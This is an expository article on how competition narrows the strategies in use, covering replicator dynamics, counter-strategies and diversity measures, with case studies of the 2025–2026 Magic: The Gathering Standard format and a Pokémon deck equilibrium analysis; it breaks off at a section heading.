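# How competition narrows the strategies in play: dominant strategies, counter-strategies and diversity in games and multi-agent learning

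## Why learners converge on one strategy, and what a counter-strategy changes

Game theory mathematically studies situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do, such as markets, animal populations, and programs that learn by playing against one another. In many of these settings, participants start with a wide range of strategies and end with very few. For example, tournament players may bring nearly identical decks of cards, and a program that trains against copies of itself may settle into one style. In other settings the range stays wide, because the more common a strategy becomes, the more players gain from learning to beat it. Whether the range narrows depends mostly on which strategies beat which, and to a lesser extent on how the participants learn.

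### Games as payoff tables

A strategy is a complete way of playing a game, such as a deck, a team composition, or a trained program's rule for choosing moves (called a policy in computer science). A payoff table lists every strategy along both the side and the top, and each cell shows what the row strategy earns against the column strategy. In rock–paper–scissors, the entries are 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss, and symmetric because both players choose from the same list.

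Chess and the card game Magic: The Gathering have too many possible strategies to list in a table, but people can tabulate how a handful of decks or trained programs fare against one another. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "meta-game" for the higher-level game such a table describes, in which a player picks a whole policy instead of a move. *Metagaming and metagames in Esports* (Kokkinakis, York and colleagues, 2021) traces the word's history through several meanings. For the game theorist Nigel Howard, in 1971, a metagame was the game that would exist if one player chose last, knowing the others' choices. Richard Garfield, who designed Magic, broadened the word to include equipment, prizes, preparation and even trash talk. In esports (organised competitive video gaming), it now usually means the popular way of playing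 that people believe to be the best. For most purposes, it is enough to use the core these meanings share, which is the choice among whole strategies before play, together with the mix of strategies currently in use.

One strategy strictly dominates another if it earns more whatever the opponent does. It weakly dominates if it never earns less and sometimes earns more. A dominant strategy strictly dominates every alternative. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In Zhang and colleagues' version, two suspects who both deny a crime serve 2 years each, and two who both confess serve 7 each. If only one confesses, that one serves 1 year and the other serves 8. Confessing saves a suspect a year in either case (1 instead of 2, or 7 instead of 8), so it is dominant. Two sensible suspects therefore both confess and serve 7 years each, although they would have served only 2 each if both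 had denied the crime.

Most games have no dominant strategy, but a player can always look for a best response, the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent or mix of opponents. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy, which may be a random mix, is a best response to the others' strategies, so nobody gains by changing alone. The only equilibrium in rock–paper–scissors is for both players to choose each option with probability one third.

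Whether an equilibrium requires players to mix strategies depends largely on whether the wins are transitive or cyclic. Wins are transitive if A beating B and B beating C implies that A beats C. The strategies can then be ranked, and the top one beats all the others. Wins are cyclic if the chain loops back to its start, as when rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock.

A prevailing strategy is the one most players use at the time, and it may not be dominant. Kokkinakis and colleagues carefully refer to strategies that players *perceive* as optimal. Usage figures are enough to show that a strategy prevails, but showing that it is dominant requires the payoff table, including the entries for opposing strategies that hardly anyone currently uses. Match records contain the least data on those entries.

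### How learners arrive at the same place

A player who knows the payoff table can rule out many strategies by deleting those that are strictly dominated, since they are never the right choice whatever the opponent does. Other strategies may then become dominated and can be deleted too. For example, a deck whose only good match-up was against a dominated deck survives the first round of deletion but is removed in the second. The procedure assumes that everyone is rational and that everyone knows it.

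Learners need none of that. The basic model of a population that adapts by trial and error is the replicator equation, which biologists introduced to describe natural selection. Let xᵢ be the share of a large population using strategy i, let Fᵢ be what strategy i earns on average against a randomly drawn opponent, and let F̄ be the average earnings of the whole population. Then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (Fᵢ − F̄)

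A strategy that earns more than average spreads and one that earns less shrinks, each in proportion to how common it already is.

The equation implies that strictly dominated strategies die out. Suppose that j strictly dominates i, and that j is present at the start. The share of i grows at the rate Fᵢ − F̄ and the share of j at the rate Fⱼ − F̄, so the logarithm of the ratio xᵢ/xⱼ changes at the rate Fᵢ − Fⱼ. Strict dominance makes that difference negative for every possible population, with a smallest gap δ > 0, so the ratio shrinks at least as fast as e^(−δt). Since xⱼ can never exceed 1, xᵢ must go to zero. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) shows that, for a broad class of such processes, strategies eliminated only in later rounds of deletion die out as well, so selection in these cases removes the same strategies that careful reasoning would rule out.

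The replicator equation also describes people who copy winners. Suppose that pairs of players occasionally meet at random and compare results, and the player who did worse switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Players can do this without understanding the game. The net flow from strategy j to strategy i is then xᵢxⱼ(Fᵢ − Fⱼ), and summing over all j gives xᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄), as in the replicator equation.

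Copying limits variety because nobody can copy a strategy that nobody uses. In *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) distinguish imitative processes, where absent strategies stay absent, from innovative ones, where they can appear. They also show that whether dominated strategies die out depends on how players choose whom to copy. A player who meets several others before deciding may use a rule that favours rare strategies or common ones. If two strategies always earn the same and the rule favours the rarer one, their shares drift toward half and half. When one of them is made slightly worse in every situation, the population still settles near half and half under some copying rules, so a strictly dominated strategy survives indefinitely. Copying therefore usually leads to convergence, with exceptions caused by the copying rule rather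 than the game.

In fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951, each player keeps a tally of the opponent's past moves and plays a best response to it. If both players open with Rock in rock–paper–scissors, they switch to Paper for a few rounds, then to Scissors for longer, then to Rock for longer still. *Time Average Replicator and Best-Reply Dynamics* (Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat, 2009) connects this process with the replicator equation. At any moment, a replicator population is playing approximately a best response to the average of its own past, and the approximation improves with time. The long-run averages of play therefore tend to behave alike whether learners copy winners or calculate best responses.

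A population can converge on one strategy even if that strategy is not dominant. For a game with two strategies, Hofbauer and Sigmund list three possible outcomes under the replicator equation, apart from the trivial case where both always earn the same. One strategy may dominate and take over, the two may settle at a stable mixture, or each may be the best response to itself, in which case whichever starts above some threshold takes over. Driving on the left or the right is a familiar example of the third outcome. Neither side is better, but the whole population ends up on one of them, and which one depends only on history.

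### Adding one strategy, then another

A small example shows both the collapse and the recovery. Start with rock–paper–scissors and add a strategy D that beats all three. Then add a counter-strategy C that beats D and loses to everything else. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
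| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

We can compare variety across the stages using the effective number of strategies, which is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the mix, exp(−Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ). It is the number of equally common strategies that would be as varied as the mix. A mix with a third each of Rock, Paper and Scissors has an effective number of exactly 3.

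With D in the game and C not yet invented, the only equilibrium is for everyone to play D, and the effective number falls to 1. D is only weakly dominant, because Paper does equally well against an opponent who is certain to play Rock. D does better than Paper if there is any chance that the opponent will play something else. A small bonus on D's wins would make D strictly dominant. Under the replicator equation, D's share x_D grows at the rate x_D(1 − x_D), because the average payoff in a symmetric zero-sum game is always zero and D earns 1 − x_D, the share of the population that it beats. The growth follows an S-shaped logistic curve. Starting from 1% of players, D reaches half of them after 4.6 units of time and 99% after 9.2. Players using fictitious play converge on D within a few rounds.

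Each switch to D makes sense for the player who makes it. In a population split evenly among the other three strategies, the first player to adopt D raises their average score from 0 to 1. Near the end, someone still playing Rock loses almost every game and can stop losing by switching. Once everyone has switched, everyone earns 0 again, because each gain came at the other players' expense. The lasting change is the loss of variety, and no single player can profitably restore it, since anyone who goes back to Rock loses to the whole field. The players end up no worse off than they started, unlike the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma. But the loss of variety hurts spectators and designers, and later any player or program that has practised only against D and then meets C.

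Adding C makes the original three strategies worth playing again. If everybody plays D, a newcomer playing C wins every game, so the all-D population has an exploitability of 1, the amount a best-responding opponent can win from it. As C spreads, Rock, Paper and Scissors return because they beat C, and D then becomes useful again because it beats them. At equilibrium, players choose D a third of the time, C a third, and Rock, Paper and Scissors a ninth each. The effective number of strategies is about 4.33, higher than before D appeared.

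The shares follow from the game's structure. Rock, Paper and Scissors now behave as a single option in a larger rock–paper–scissors, where D beats the group, the group beats C, and C beats D. Thananopavarn (2024), in *Nash Equilibria of Rock Paper Scissors Variants*, proves that, in general, when a whole game replaces one strategy in another game, the inner game's equilibrium divides up the replaced strategy's share. The paper includes this game under the name Rock Paper Scissors Turtle Balloon.

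C is a poor strategy by almost any other standard. It has only one good match-up in the table, and it had none before D arrived. Until then, an even mixture of Rock, Paper and Scissors scored a full point more than C against every opponent, although none of the three strictly dominated C on its own. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* gives a theorem that the replicator equation drives a strictly dominated strategy's share toward zero, whether a single strategy or a mixture dominates it. Here, C's share relative to the others falls by a factor of about 22,000 in ten units of time. The share never reaches zero in the equation, but a real population of a few thousand players would have lost C entirely. If D then arrived, copying could not bring C back. Somebody would have to invent it again, and until then an observer would have good reason to call D unbeatable.

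A counter-strategy restores variety only if it loses to something that D beats. Had C beaten all four of the others, players would have abandoned D for C and the effective number would have stayed at 1. The size of C's win over D also matters. Suppose C wins an amount w against D and the other payoffs stay the same. The original three lose 1 to D and gain 1 from C, so they break even only when D and C are equally common. D breaks even only when the combined share of the original three is w times C's. Together these conditions give D and C a share of 1/(2 + w) each and leave w/(2 + w) for the original three.

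| Strategies available | Equilibrium shares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, Paper, Scissors | one third each | 3 |
| The same and D | D alone | 1 |
| The same, D, and C with w = 1 | D 1/3, C 1/3, the others 1/9 each | 4.33 |
| The same, D, and C with w = 0.2 | D 45.5%, C 45.5%, the others 3.0% each | 2.81 |
| The same, D, and C with w = 3 | 20% each | 5 |

With w at 0.2, the original three strategies share about 9% of play. Oddly, C is more common when it is weaker against D. Its advantage over D is now so slight that a small number of opponents that beat C is enough to cancel it, so the field consists mostly of D and C. The two strategies take about 45% each because C wins too little against D, though a game designer who sees those shares might conclude that both are too strong. For all five strategies to be used equally, C would have to win three times the normal stake against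 D.

In *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Brandl (2016) calculates how often randomly drawn games collapse to a single strategy. Whenever the equilibrium is unique, it uses an odd number of strategies, which is why adding D alone to rock–paper–scissors could not have produced a four-way mix. Under fairly general conditions, every odd-sized set of strategies is equally likely to be the one the equilibrium uses, with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ for n strategies. A game with five strategies therefore collapses to one with probability 5/16. With twenty strategies, the probability is about 1 in 26,000, and the equilibrium uses ten on average. Collapse is plainly not that rare in real games with many strategies, most likely because their payoffs are far from random. Strong strategies tend to beat weak ones consistently, and on the "spinning-top" account of real games,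 cycles are common among middling strategies and scarce near the top.

### Circling without settling

Even when an equilibrium includes five strategies, observers may not see all five in use. Suppose the population in the example (with w = 1) is 98% D, with 1% C and 1% split evenly among the original three. C does extremely well and spreads. By the time C is common, D is rare and the original three are winning. After they take over, D returns.

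Under the replicator equation this goes on forever. If pᵢ are the equilibrium shares, the quantity Σ pᵢ ln xᵢ changes at a rate equal to what the equilibrium mix earns against the current population. In a symmetric zero-sum game whose equilibrium includes every strategy, that payoff is always zero, so the quantity stays constant and the population can never get closer to equilibrium than it was at the start. *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) expresses the same fact by saying that play cycles at a constant Kullback–Leibler divergence from the equilibrium. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. In the example, the product of D's share, C's share and the group's share stays constant. The population that began at 98% D therefore passes through a phase of 98% C, and then one in which Rock, Paper and Scissors together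 make up 98%.

Hofbauer and colleagues show that in two-player zero-sum games, the time average of replicator play converges to the set of equilibria, and the same is true of fictitious play. *Preference graphs* (2025) sets this within a wider theorem that in zero-sum games the average play of any "no-regret" learners approaches equilibrium. Such learners do at least as well in the long run as the best fixed strategy in hindsight. The population above therefore averages out near a third D and a third C, even though its effective number of strategies is only 1.13 at the start. A single tournament, or the latest version of a program in training, may show almost nothing but one strategy even when the game's equilibrium is quite varied.

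Outside zero-sum games, the prospects are worse. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that in rock–paper–scissors, if the reward for winning is larger than the penalty for losing, the population spirals in toward an equal mix of the three strategies. If the penalty is larger, the population spirals outward and lingers near all-Rock, then all-Paper, then all-Scissors, coming closer to each on every pass. Nearly everyone is then playing the same strategy at almost any given time, even though the game's equilibrium is perfectly balanced. A cleverer learning rule wouldn't remove the problem altogether, because any rule that always moves toward better replies and responds smoothly to the payoffs fails to reach equilibrium in some games.

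### How many strategies, and how evenly used

The number of strategies in use can be much higher than the effective number, which also depends on how evenly people use them. A tournament with one deck at 91% and nine others at 1% each has ten strategies but an effective number of about 1.65. The equilibrium with the weak counter-strategy contains all five strategies, but its effective number is 2.81, lower than that of plain rock–paper–scissors. Other formulas weigh rare strategies differently. One divided by the sum of the squared shares is 3.86 for the mix that scores 4.33 by entropy, so figures from different sources are comparable only if they use the same formula.

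All such measures also depend on what counts as a separate strategy. Thananopavarn adds to rock–paper–scissors a second Scissors, which loses to the first and is otherwise identical. The equilibrium never uses it, so the effective number stays at 3. If the two versions tie, however, the payoffs allow players to split evenly between them, and the effective number rises to 3.78 although the game has not changed in any way that matters. Card players face this problem whenever two decks differ by a few cards, and people who train populations of programs face it constantly. Some of them therefore use a measure called effective diversity, which is calculated from the payoff table and ignores the strategies' labels.

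## Magic: The Gathering in 2025: one deck takes over a tournament format

Magic: The Gathering is a two-player card game in which each player builds a deck beforehand from the cards a tournament format allows. The Standard format allows only sets from the last few years, and older sets leave on a schedule called rotation. Players register their decks before they know who they will play, and between the games of a match they can change their decks only by swapping in cards from a small reserve called the sideboard. From August to early November 2025, about 30% of players at the largest Standard tournaments registered the same deck, Izzet Cauldron, and won roughly 61% of their matches against other decks. On 10 November the publisher, Wizards of the Coast, banned two of the deck's cards and one from a rival deck that had briefly beaten it.

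### How the combination works

Players spend mana to play cards, and lands normally supply about one more mana each turn than the turn before. Vivi Ornitier, a creature released in June 2025, lets a player exceed that limit. Once a turn, without using any resources, it produces as much mana as it has power, the number that also sets how much damage it deals.

Agatha's Soul Cauldron, a card from 2023, spreads this ability to other creatures. Its owner can remove a creature card from a discard pile and give that card's abilities to every creature they control that has a +1/+1 counter (a marker that makes it stronger). Players of Izzet Cauldron ("Izzet" is the players' word for blue and red) discarded Vivi on purpose and removed it with the Cauldron. Two other cards, Marauding Mako and Proft's Eidetic Memory, supplied the counters. Hipsters of the Coast, a Magic news site, pointed out that the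 once-a-turn limit hardly mattered when several creatures could each use the ability. Karsten (2025) noted in *Metagame Mentor*, a weekly column on the publisher's tournament site, that a player could jump from two mana to fifteen in one turn.

Opponents could stop the combination with Rest in Peace, which shuts off the Cauldron by emptying the discard piles, or with one of several low-mana spells that kill Vivi. But the deck could also win without the combination. An opening with Mako and Eidetic Memory could produce two large attackers by the third turn, and Rest in Peace didn't stop them. Shoot the Sheriff, a common removal spell, could kill Vivi but not Mako. Eidetic Memory also lets its owner draw a card when it enters play, so an opponent who used a card to destroy it ended up one card behind.

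### From three players to a third of the field

Three players brought an early version of the Izzet Cauldron deck to a Pro Tour, the top tier of invitational tournaments, in June 2025. Izzet Prowess was the most common deck there, with 42% of the field. On 30 June, Wizards banned seven cards in Standard, including Cori-Steel Cutter, the central card in Izzet Prowess, but left the Cauldron deck alone. Rotation then removed five older sets, and with them one of the lowest-mana answers to Vivi. By mid-August, Izzet Cauldron had 41.4% of what Karsten calls the winner's metagame, in which each deck counts in proportion to its wins minus its losses.

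Three large open tournaments followed, in Orlando, Baltimore and Liverpool. The figures below come from Karsten's columns of 4 September, 30 October and 6 November. The win rates exclude mirror matches, in which both players use the same deck. The Orlando shares and win rates include smaller events held there that weekend.

| | Orlando (August) | Baltimore (October) | Liverpool (October–November) |
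|---|---|---|---|
| Izzet Cauldron, share of field | 29.9% | 31.9% | 29.2% |
| Izzet Cauldron, win rate | 63.1% | 61.3% | 60.6% |
| Izzet Cauldron, places in the top eight | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Mono-Red Aggro, share of field | 4.4% | 18.5% | 19.2% |
| Mono-Red Aggro, win rate | 62.0% | 48.5% | 46.1% |
| Winning deck | Mono-Red Aggro | Mono-Red Leyline | Izzet Cauldron |

Only players with good first-day records advance to the second day. At Orlando, according to Cards Realm, the deck's share of the field rose from 30% on the first day to 54% on the second, so Cauldron players advanced at about 2.7 times the rate of other players. Star City Games' *Vivi Ornitier One Of Three Magic Cards Banned In Standard* reports that the deck also made up more than half of the second-day field at Baltimore. Even though no player changes decks, the deck's share grows over a weekend in the way the replicator equation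 describes over a longer time.

Izzet Cauldron won only one of the three titles. This is weak evidence of its strength, because a title depends on three knockout matches at the end, while the win rates cover hundreds of matches.

### Why competitors copy the deck

A modest edge in each match adds up over a tournament. If mirror matches are even and the Orlando win rates hold, a Cauldron player wins about 59% of all matches, and a player of Dimir Midrange, the second most common deck there, wins about 48%. One player finished 20th at Orlando by winning eleven of fifteen matches. A Cauldron player has about a 19% chance of winning at least that many, and a Dimir player about 4%. The ratio between their chances is even larger for the records needed to reach the top eight, who receive the invitations to the Pro Tour. This calculation probably overstates how much a given player gains by switching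 to Cauldron, because strong players may have adopted the deck sooner, which would raise its win rate.

Players can find a list to copy in minutes. Magic Online, one of the game's two online versions, publishes lists from its tournaments, and Karsten's columns link each type of deck to a successful example. Players who change the usual list often copy the change from someone else. Alexey Paulot won at Liverpool with a version containing Opt, a one-mana card-drawing spell that only three of the 170 Cauldron players there used. Paulot credited Zachary Kiihne, who had finished ninth in Baltimore a week earlier and whose list Paulot had tested and liked.

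The following January, Tristan Wylde-Larue won the United States Regional Championship with a new version of a deck built on Nature's Rhythm, a card that fetches creatures. Players at the next Pro Tour had three days to submit their deck lists. According to Magic.gg's *Pro Tour Lorwyn Eclipsed Standard Metagame Breakdown* (2026), many adopted his colours and adjusted individual cards, and 46 of the 306 players registered decks of that type.

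About 70% of the players in Liverpool brought a deck other than Izzet Cauldron. Jacopo di Napoli, who reached the top eight with Izzet Cauldron, said it was "objectively wrong to play anything else in this meta". Alexander Gimenez Ortega reached the same top eight with Sultai Reanimator, which he described as "fun, powerful, and my own deck".

### The Mono-Red counter-strategy

Published lists also spread the decks that beat the prevailing one. Brennan Roy won Orlando with Mono-Red Aggro, which relies on low-mana creatures and direct damage. Few people played it that weekend, but those who did won 96 of 163 matches (59%) against Izzet Cauldron, a margin unlikely to be luck alone. Their best card was Razorkin Needlehead, which damages opponents whenever they draw a card, something Cauldron players did constantly. Torch the Tower kills Needlehead for little mana, but Cauldron was so popular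 that most of its players had cut copies of that spell to do better against each other, which made them easier for Mono-Red to beat.

Wizards of the Coast responded on 9 September with a post describing Mono-Red as "rebalancing the scales". On MTG Arena, the game's other online version, more people were playing Mono-Red than Izzet Cauldron. Mono-Red also had a better record against the field and won more than 60% of its matches against Cauldron. The company thought Mono-Red might be the best deck in the format.

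Players took up Mono-Red quickly. In Karsten's column of 9 October, it had 20.8% of the winner's metagame, up from 3.3% in August. But Cauldron players were already putting Torch the Tower back into their decks, and Karsten reported that by Baltimore this had turned the match-up in their favour again. Mono-Red's overall win rate fell from 62% to 48.5%, and then to 46.1% in Liverpool. Izzet Cauldron's win rate fell by only two and a half points between Orlando and Liverpool, so the change seems to have hurt its players little, though it may have hurt them in mirror matches, which those figures leave out.

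In a fixed payoff table, a counter-strategy keeps its advantage however often people use it. But a Magic player can fix a bad match-up by changing three or four of a deck's sixty cards. The changed deck is technically a new strategy, though tournament tables list it under the old name because so few cards differ. A counter-strategy can therefore lose its advantage while the prevailing deck appears unchanged.

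The advantage of playing an unexpected deck also shrinks once others copy it. In Baltimore, Simic Ouroboroid players won 24 matches and lost 22 against Izzet Cauldron, and won 56.4% of their matches against the whole field. More people brought the deck to Liverpool a week later, and its win rate dropped to 44.9%. Karsten thought a likely reason was that opponents had learned what to expect. Alexandre MacIsaac won Baltimore with Mono-Red Leyline, a faster red deck that only three people had registered. He had stuck with it because "no one's sideboarding against it".

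After Liverpool, Karsten concluded that a well-tuned Izzet Cauldron had virtually no bad match-ups. If that was right and every player cared only about winning, the whole field would switch to the deck and stay with it, which would be a Nash equilibrium. The deck might still not have been a dominant strategy, because no tournament tests it against a field of rarer decks.

### What the publisher weighs before a ban

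Wizards knew by early September that Vivi "likely needs to go", but waited two more months. Players had already bought cards and booked travel for a season of qualifying tournaments that ran until 9 November, and a surprise ban would have hurt them most. The company had tried banning cards without fixed dates a few years earlier, and recalled "chaos", with speculation every weekend. It also noted that play in shops and on Arena was much less lopsided than at top tournaments. It expected the format to keep changing, and wanted to see where it settled before choosing which cards to ban. As a compromise, it moved the next scheduled announcement from 24 to 10 November and promised more frequent dates in 2026.

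*Banned and Restricted November 10 2025* (Klomparens, Klomparens and colleagues, 2025) justified acting against the deck by citing its "unacceptably high win and play rates over a sustained duration" and the lack of any clear way to counter it. It gave no numerical threshold, although in June the company had said that Izzet Prowess, at 36% and 42% of the field at two major tournaments, clearly exceeded the level for an emergency ban. How a deck plays also matters. Star City Games objected to the deck's long turns, in which one player takes action after action while the other waits. In Pauper, another format, officials banned High Tide partly because it was slow to play and unpleasant to face.

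A format can look varied and still give cause for a ban. Klomparens and colleagues also banned a Mono-Red card in the Pioneer format, where a recent online tournament had five different decks in its elimination rounds. They judged that too much of the format consisted of Mono-Red and decks built specifically to beat it. This situation resembles the earlier example with a weak counter-strategy.

In Standard, they banned Vivi instead of the Cauldron because they expected Vivi to cause more trouble with future cards. They also banned Proft's Eidetic Memory, fearing that the deck would still be among the best without Vivi. This fear was supported by the results in Liverpool, where players of Izzet Proft, a similar deck with neither Vivi nor the Cauldron, won 54.2% of their matches.

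The third card, Screaming Nemesis, came from Mono-Red. By then Mono-Red was losing more often than it won at the large tournaments, but Wizards' internal data led Klomparens and colleagues to worry that it would take over once Izzet Cauldron was gone. Opponents usually defend against fast red decks by blocking with large creatures or gaining life. Screaming Nemesis punished blocking and could stop an opponent from gaining life for the rest of the game, so it threatened to drive out the decks that could have kept Mono-Red from taking over.

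### Did the bans restore variety?

The mix of decks at major tournaments became more diverse for about three months and then narrowed again. Some published breakdowns group rare decks as "other", which makes entropy unreliable. The last column below therefore gives one divided by the sum of the decks' squared shares, which rare decks hardly affect.

| Event | Decks | Most-played deck | Its share | Variety |
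|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlando, August 2025 | over 1,000 | Izzet Cauldron | 29.9% | 8.4 |
| Baltimore, October 2025 | 546 | Izzet Cauldron | 31.9% | 6.7 |
| Liverpool, October–November 2025 | 580 | Izzet Cauldron | 29.2% | 7.3 |
| World Championship, December 2025 | 126 | Izzet Lessons | 18.3% | 9.3 |
| Pro Tour, January 2026 | 306 | Simic Rhythm | 15.7% | 13.6 |
| Three championships, February 2026 | 1,552 | Izzet Lessons | 11.0% | 19 |
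| Pro Tour, May 2026 | 325 | Izzet Prowess | 30.5% | 6.7 |

The December figures come from *Magic World Championship 31 Standard Metagame Breakdown* (Karsten, 2025), the February figures from *Metagame Mentor* (Karsten, 2026), and the May figures from *Pro Tour Secrets of Strixhaven Standard Metagame Breakdown* (Magic.gg). The events are not perfectly comparable, because Pro Tours are small and invitation-only, and teams that practise together often register the same deck. The February total also combines three tournaments.

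The January figure also depends on what counts as one deck. The decks of 106 players were built around the same creatures and Nature's Rhythm but went by various names. Counting them as one deck raises the most popular deck's share to 34.6% and cuts the variety score from 13.6 to 6.9, about its level before the ban.

The ban also does not fully explain the wider field in December, because a set with hundreds of new cards arrived at almost the same time. The Izzet Lessons deck relied almost entirely on spells from that set. MTGGoldfish's *Standard Challenge 32* (2025), an online event three days after the ban, comes closer to isolating the ban's effect. The most common deck there made up 18.75% of the field, but that was only six of 32 decks.

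Removing the leading deck can also make room for the next one. Six weeks after the June ban on Cori-Steel Cutter, Izzet Cauldron reached 41.4% of the winner's metagame, though rotation also contributed. In the older Legacy format, Dimir Reanimator remained the leading deck for years through several bans, until Klomparens and colleagues banned its central card, Entomb.

*Competitive Balance Through Diversity and Technological Ambidexterity*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University (Breuer, 2020), examined which kinds of intervention improve competitive balance in Magic. It used tournament data over time from four of the game's formats and represented competitive balance with two measures: how evenly play was spread across cards and decks, and whether new cards were both novel and compatible with existing ones. Separate regressions tested three kinds of intervention: changing the mixture of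 elements in the game, changing their absolute values, and changing the pattern of mapping between them. Only changes in the mixture had a significant positive effect. Bans and new sets both seem to be changes of this kind, since they alter which cards are available.

The result supports bans less strongly than it may appear to. Changes in the mixture correlated strongly with the other two kinds of intervention, and Breuer gives this as part of the reason those two showed no effect. Publishers also tend to step in when variety is already unusually low, so it would probably recover somewhat even if they did nothing. Because the outcome combines two measures, the score can also improve without players using more decks.

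At the January Pro Tour, players found a way to counter a widely played card without a ban. Nearly 45% of players had registered decks containing Badgermole Cub, a creature that speeds up mana production. One team had built a deck around Sunderflock, which returns most of the opposing creatures to their owner's hand. In Magic.gg's *Day One Highlights at Pro Tour Lorwyn Eclipsed*, the team's captain, Andrew Elenbogen, put the deck's win rate at 65% against Cub decks and 45% against everything else. At those rates, the deck would win more than half its matches whenever Cub decks made up more than a quarter of the field, and about 54% of them at this Pro Tour.

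*Day Two Highlights at Pro Tour Lorwyn Eclipsed* (Hosler, 2026) reported that the Cub decks "fell flat" against a handful of decks designed to beat them, and that the top eight contained seven different deck types. In February, with the Cub still legal, Simic Rhythm made up only 7.2% of the field. Unlike Mono-Red at Orlando, which beat nearly everything, Sunderflock decks did well only while their target was common.

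The most varied field in the table did not last either. Izzet Prowess made up only 4.1% of that field but won 60% of its matches, and by May, helped by new cards, it was the most-played deck at the Pro Tour. Wizards announced further bans on 10 August 2026, and by September the Cub was gone too. According to Karsten's column of 3 September 2026, Mono-Green Landfall held 27.8% of the winner's metagame in the second half of August, close to Izzet Cauldron's 29.3% in October 2025. But the next two decks together held about 23%, compared with 40% in October.

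## Pokémon and Hearthstone: do players choose the decks that the match-up table favours?

The Magic records show which decks players chose and how often those decks won. To test whether players approach equilibrium, we also need to know how each common deck performs against every other. Two analyses of other card games, Pokémon and Hearthstone, include these match-up results. In both games, the mix of decks was far from equilibrium, and the most popular deck was more common than it would be at equilibrium. But Pokémon's most popular deck had below-average results, while Hearthstone's was one of the most successful in the game.

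### Dragapult's record

In *From Rules to Nash Equilibria*, Ramos and Soria (2026) analysed the Pokémon Trading Card Game, a two-player game with 60-card decks, using data from events with at least 50 players between 29 January and 19 February 2026. They tabulated how the 14 most common deck types, which made up 69.5% of the field, fared against each other. They checked their equilibrium calculations in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies proofs.

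The most-played deck was Dragapult Dusknoir, named after its main cards, with 15.5% of the field. Its win rate against the 14 decks averaged 46.7%, weighted by how common each deck was. Grimmsnarl Froslass had the highest average, 52.7%, but made up only 5.1% of the field. Ramos and Soria call this mismatch between popularity and win rate the "popularity paradox".

Dragapult's average comes from one row of the table. The shares below are rescaled so that the 14 decks add up to 100%, and the win rate for the last group is calculated from the total.

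| Opponent | Share of the 14 decks | Dragapult's win rate | Equilibrium share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragapult Dusknoir | 22.3% | 49.4% | 0 |
| Gholdengo Lunatone | 14.2% | 43.6% | 9.1% |
| Grimmsnarl Froslass | 7.3% | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Mega Absol Box | 7.2% | 38.2% | 10.2% |
| Gardevoir | 6.6% | 34.3% | 4.3% |
| Charizard Noctowl | 6.2% | 64.1% | 10.2% |
| The other eight | 36.1% | 48.9% | 31.9% |

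Multiplying each share by the win rate beside it and adding the results gives 46.7%. Dragapult does badly against four of its five most common rivals, and its large advantage over Charizard does not make up for that.

Comparing Dragapult's win rate with 50% exaggerates the paradox, because the average across all 14 decks is only about 48.0%. Ramos and Soria count a tie as a third of a win, since tournaments award three points for a win and one for a tie, so the two decks' win rates in a match-up add up to less than 100%. For example, Gholdengo won 988 matches against Dragapult, lost 813 and tied 266, which gives Gholdengo 52.1% and Dragapult 43.6%. Dragapult's overall win rate of 46.7% is 3.3 points below 50% but only 1.3 points below the average. Its 95% interval runs from 45.5% to 47.9%, which barely excludes the average.

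A popular deck may also attract weaker players, which would lower its win rate. Ramos and Soria think skill differences are unlikely to shift every match-up by more than five points. But by their calculation, a shift of 3.4 points would raise Dragapult's win rate to 50%, and about two points would raise it to the average of the field. Skill could therefore explain the whole shortfall, although nobody has measured whether it does.

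### An equilibrium with less variety than the field

To find the equilibrium, Ramos and Soria adjusted the table so that each pair of win rates adds up to 100%, which is the same as counting a tie as half a win. The adjusted game has one symmetric equilibrium, with seven decks. Grimmsnarl has 34.3% of play, Raging Bolt Ogerpon has 29.4%, and Charizard Noctowl, Mega Absol, Gholdengo, Gardevoir and Alakazam Dudunsparce share the rest. Dragapult is absent because it would win only 46.0% against this mix, while each of the seven wins 50%. But none of the other five decks named in the table dominates Dragapult, because none does nearly as well against Charizard as Dragapult does.

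The decks in use in this game are more varied because players do not optimise fully. If they moved to this equilibrium, the effective number of strategies among the 14 decks would fall from 11.7 to 5.1, and the most common deck's share would rise from 22% to 34%.

The equilibrium also includes decks that were doing poorly at the time. Raging Bolt made up only 4.7% of play among the 14 decks and had a slightly below-average win rate of 47.9%. Its main strength is a 67.3% win rate against Mega Absol, which beats Grimmsnarl. Grimmsnarl beats Dragapult. Like the counter-strategy in the earlier five-strategy example, Raging Bolt becomes much more useful once Mega Absol is common.

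Replicator dynamics therefore don't lead straight to the equilibrium. Starting from the observed shares, the five decks with above-average win rates grow, including Grimmsnarl, Mega Absol and Gardevoir. The other nine shrink, including Dragapult but also Raging Bolt and Alakazam, which are both part of the equilibrium.

Ramos and Soria compared three of these predictions with trend data from the day after their study period. Mega Absol and Gardevoir were rising as predicted, but Grimmsnarl was falling, a decline they attribute to the rise of Mega Absol. Random guesses would get at least two of the three right half the time, so this check is weak evidence of the model's accuracy.

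Dragapult did not fade either. Wargamer's *The upcoming Pokémon TCG North America International Championships ring in three years*, a preview of the 2026 event, expected many Dragapult decks for the third year running. This does not test the prediction cleanly, because new sets and rotation change the payoff table. In Ultimate Guard's *How Dragapult ex is dominating the Pokémon TCG Metagame*, a player says the deck proved even stronger than expected after one such rotation.

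### Sampling error and the choice of equilibrium decks

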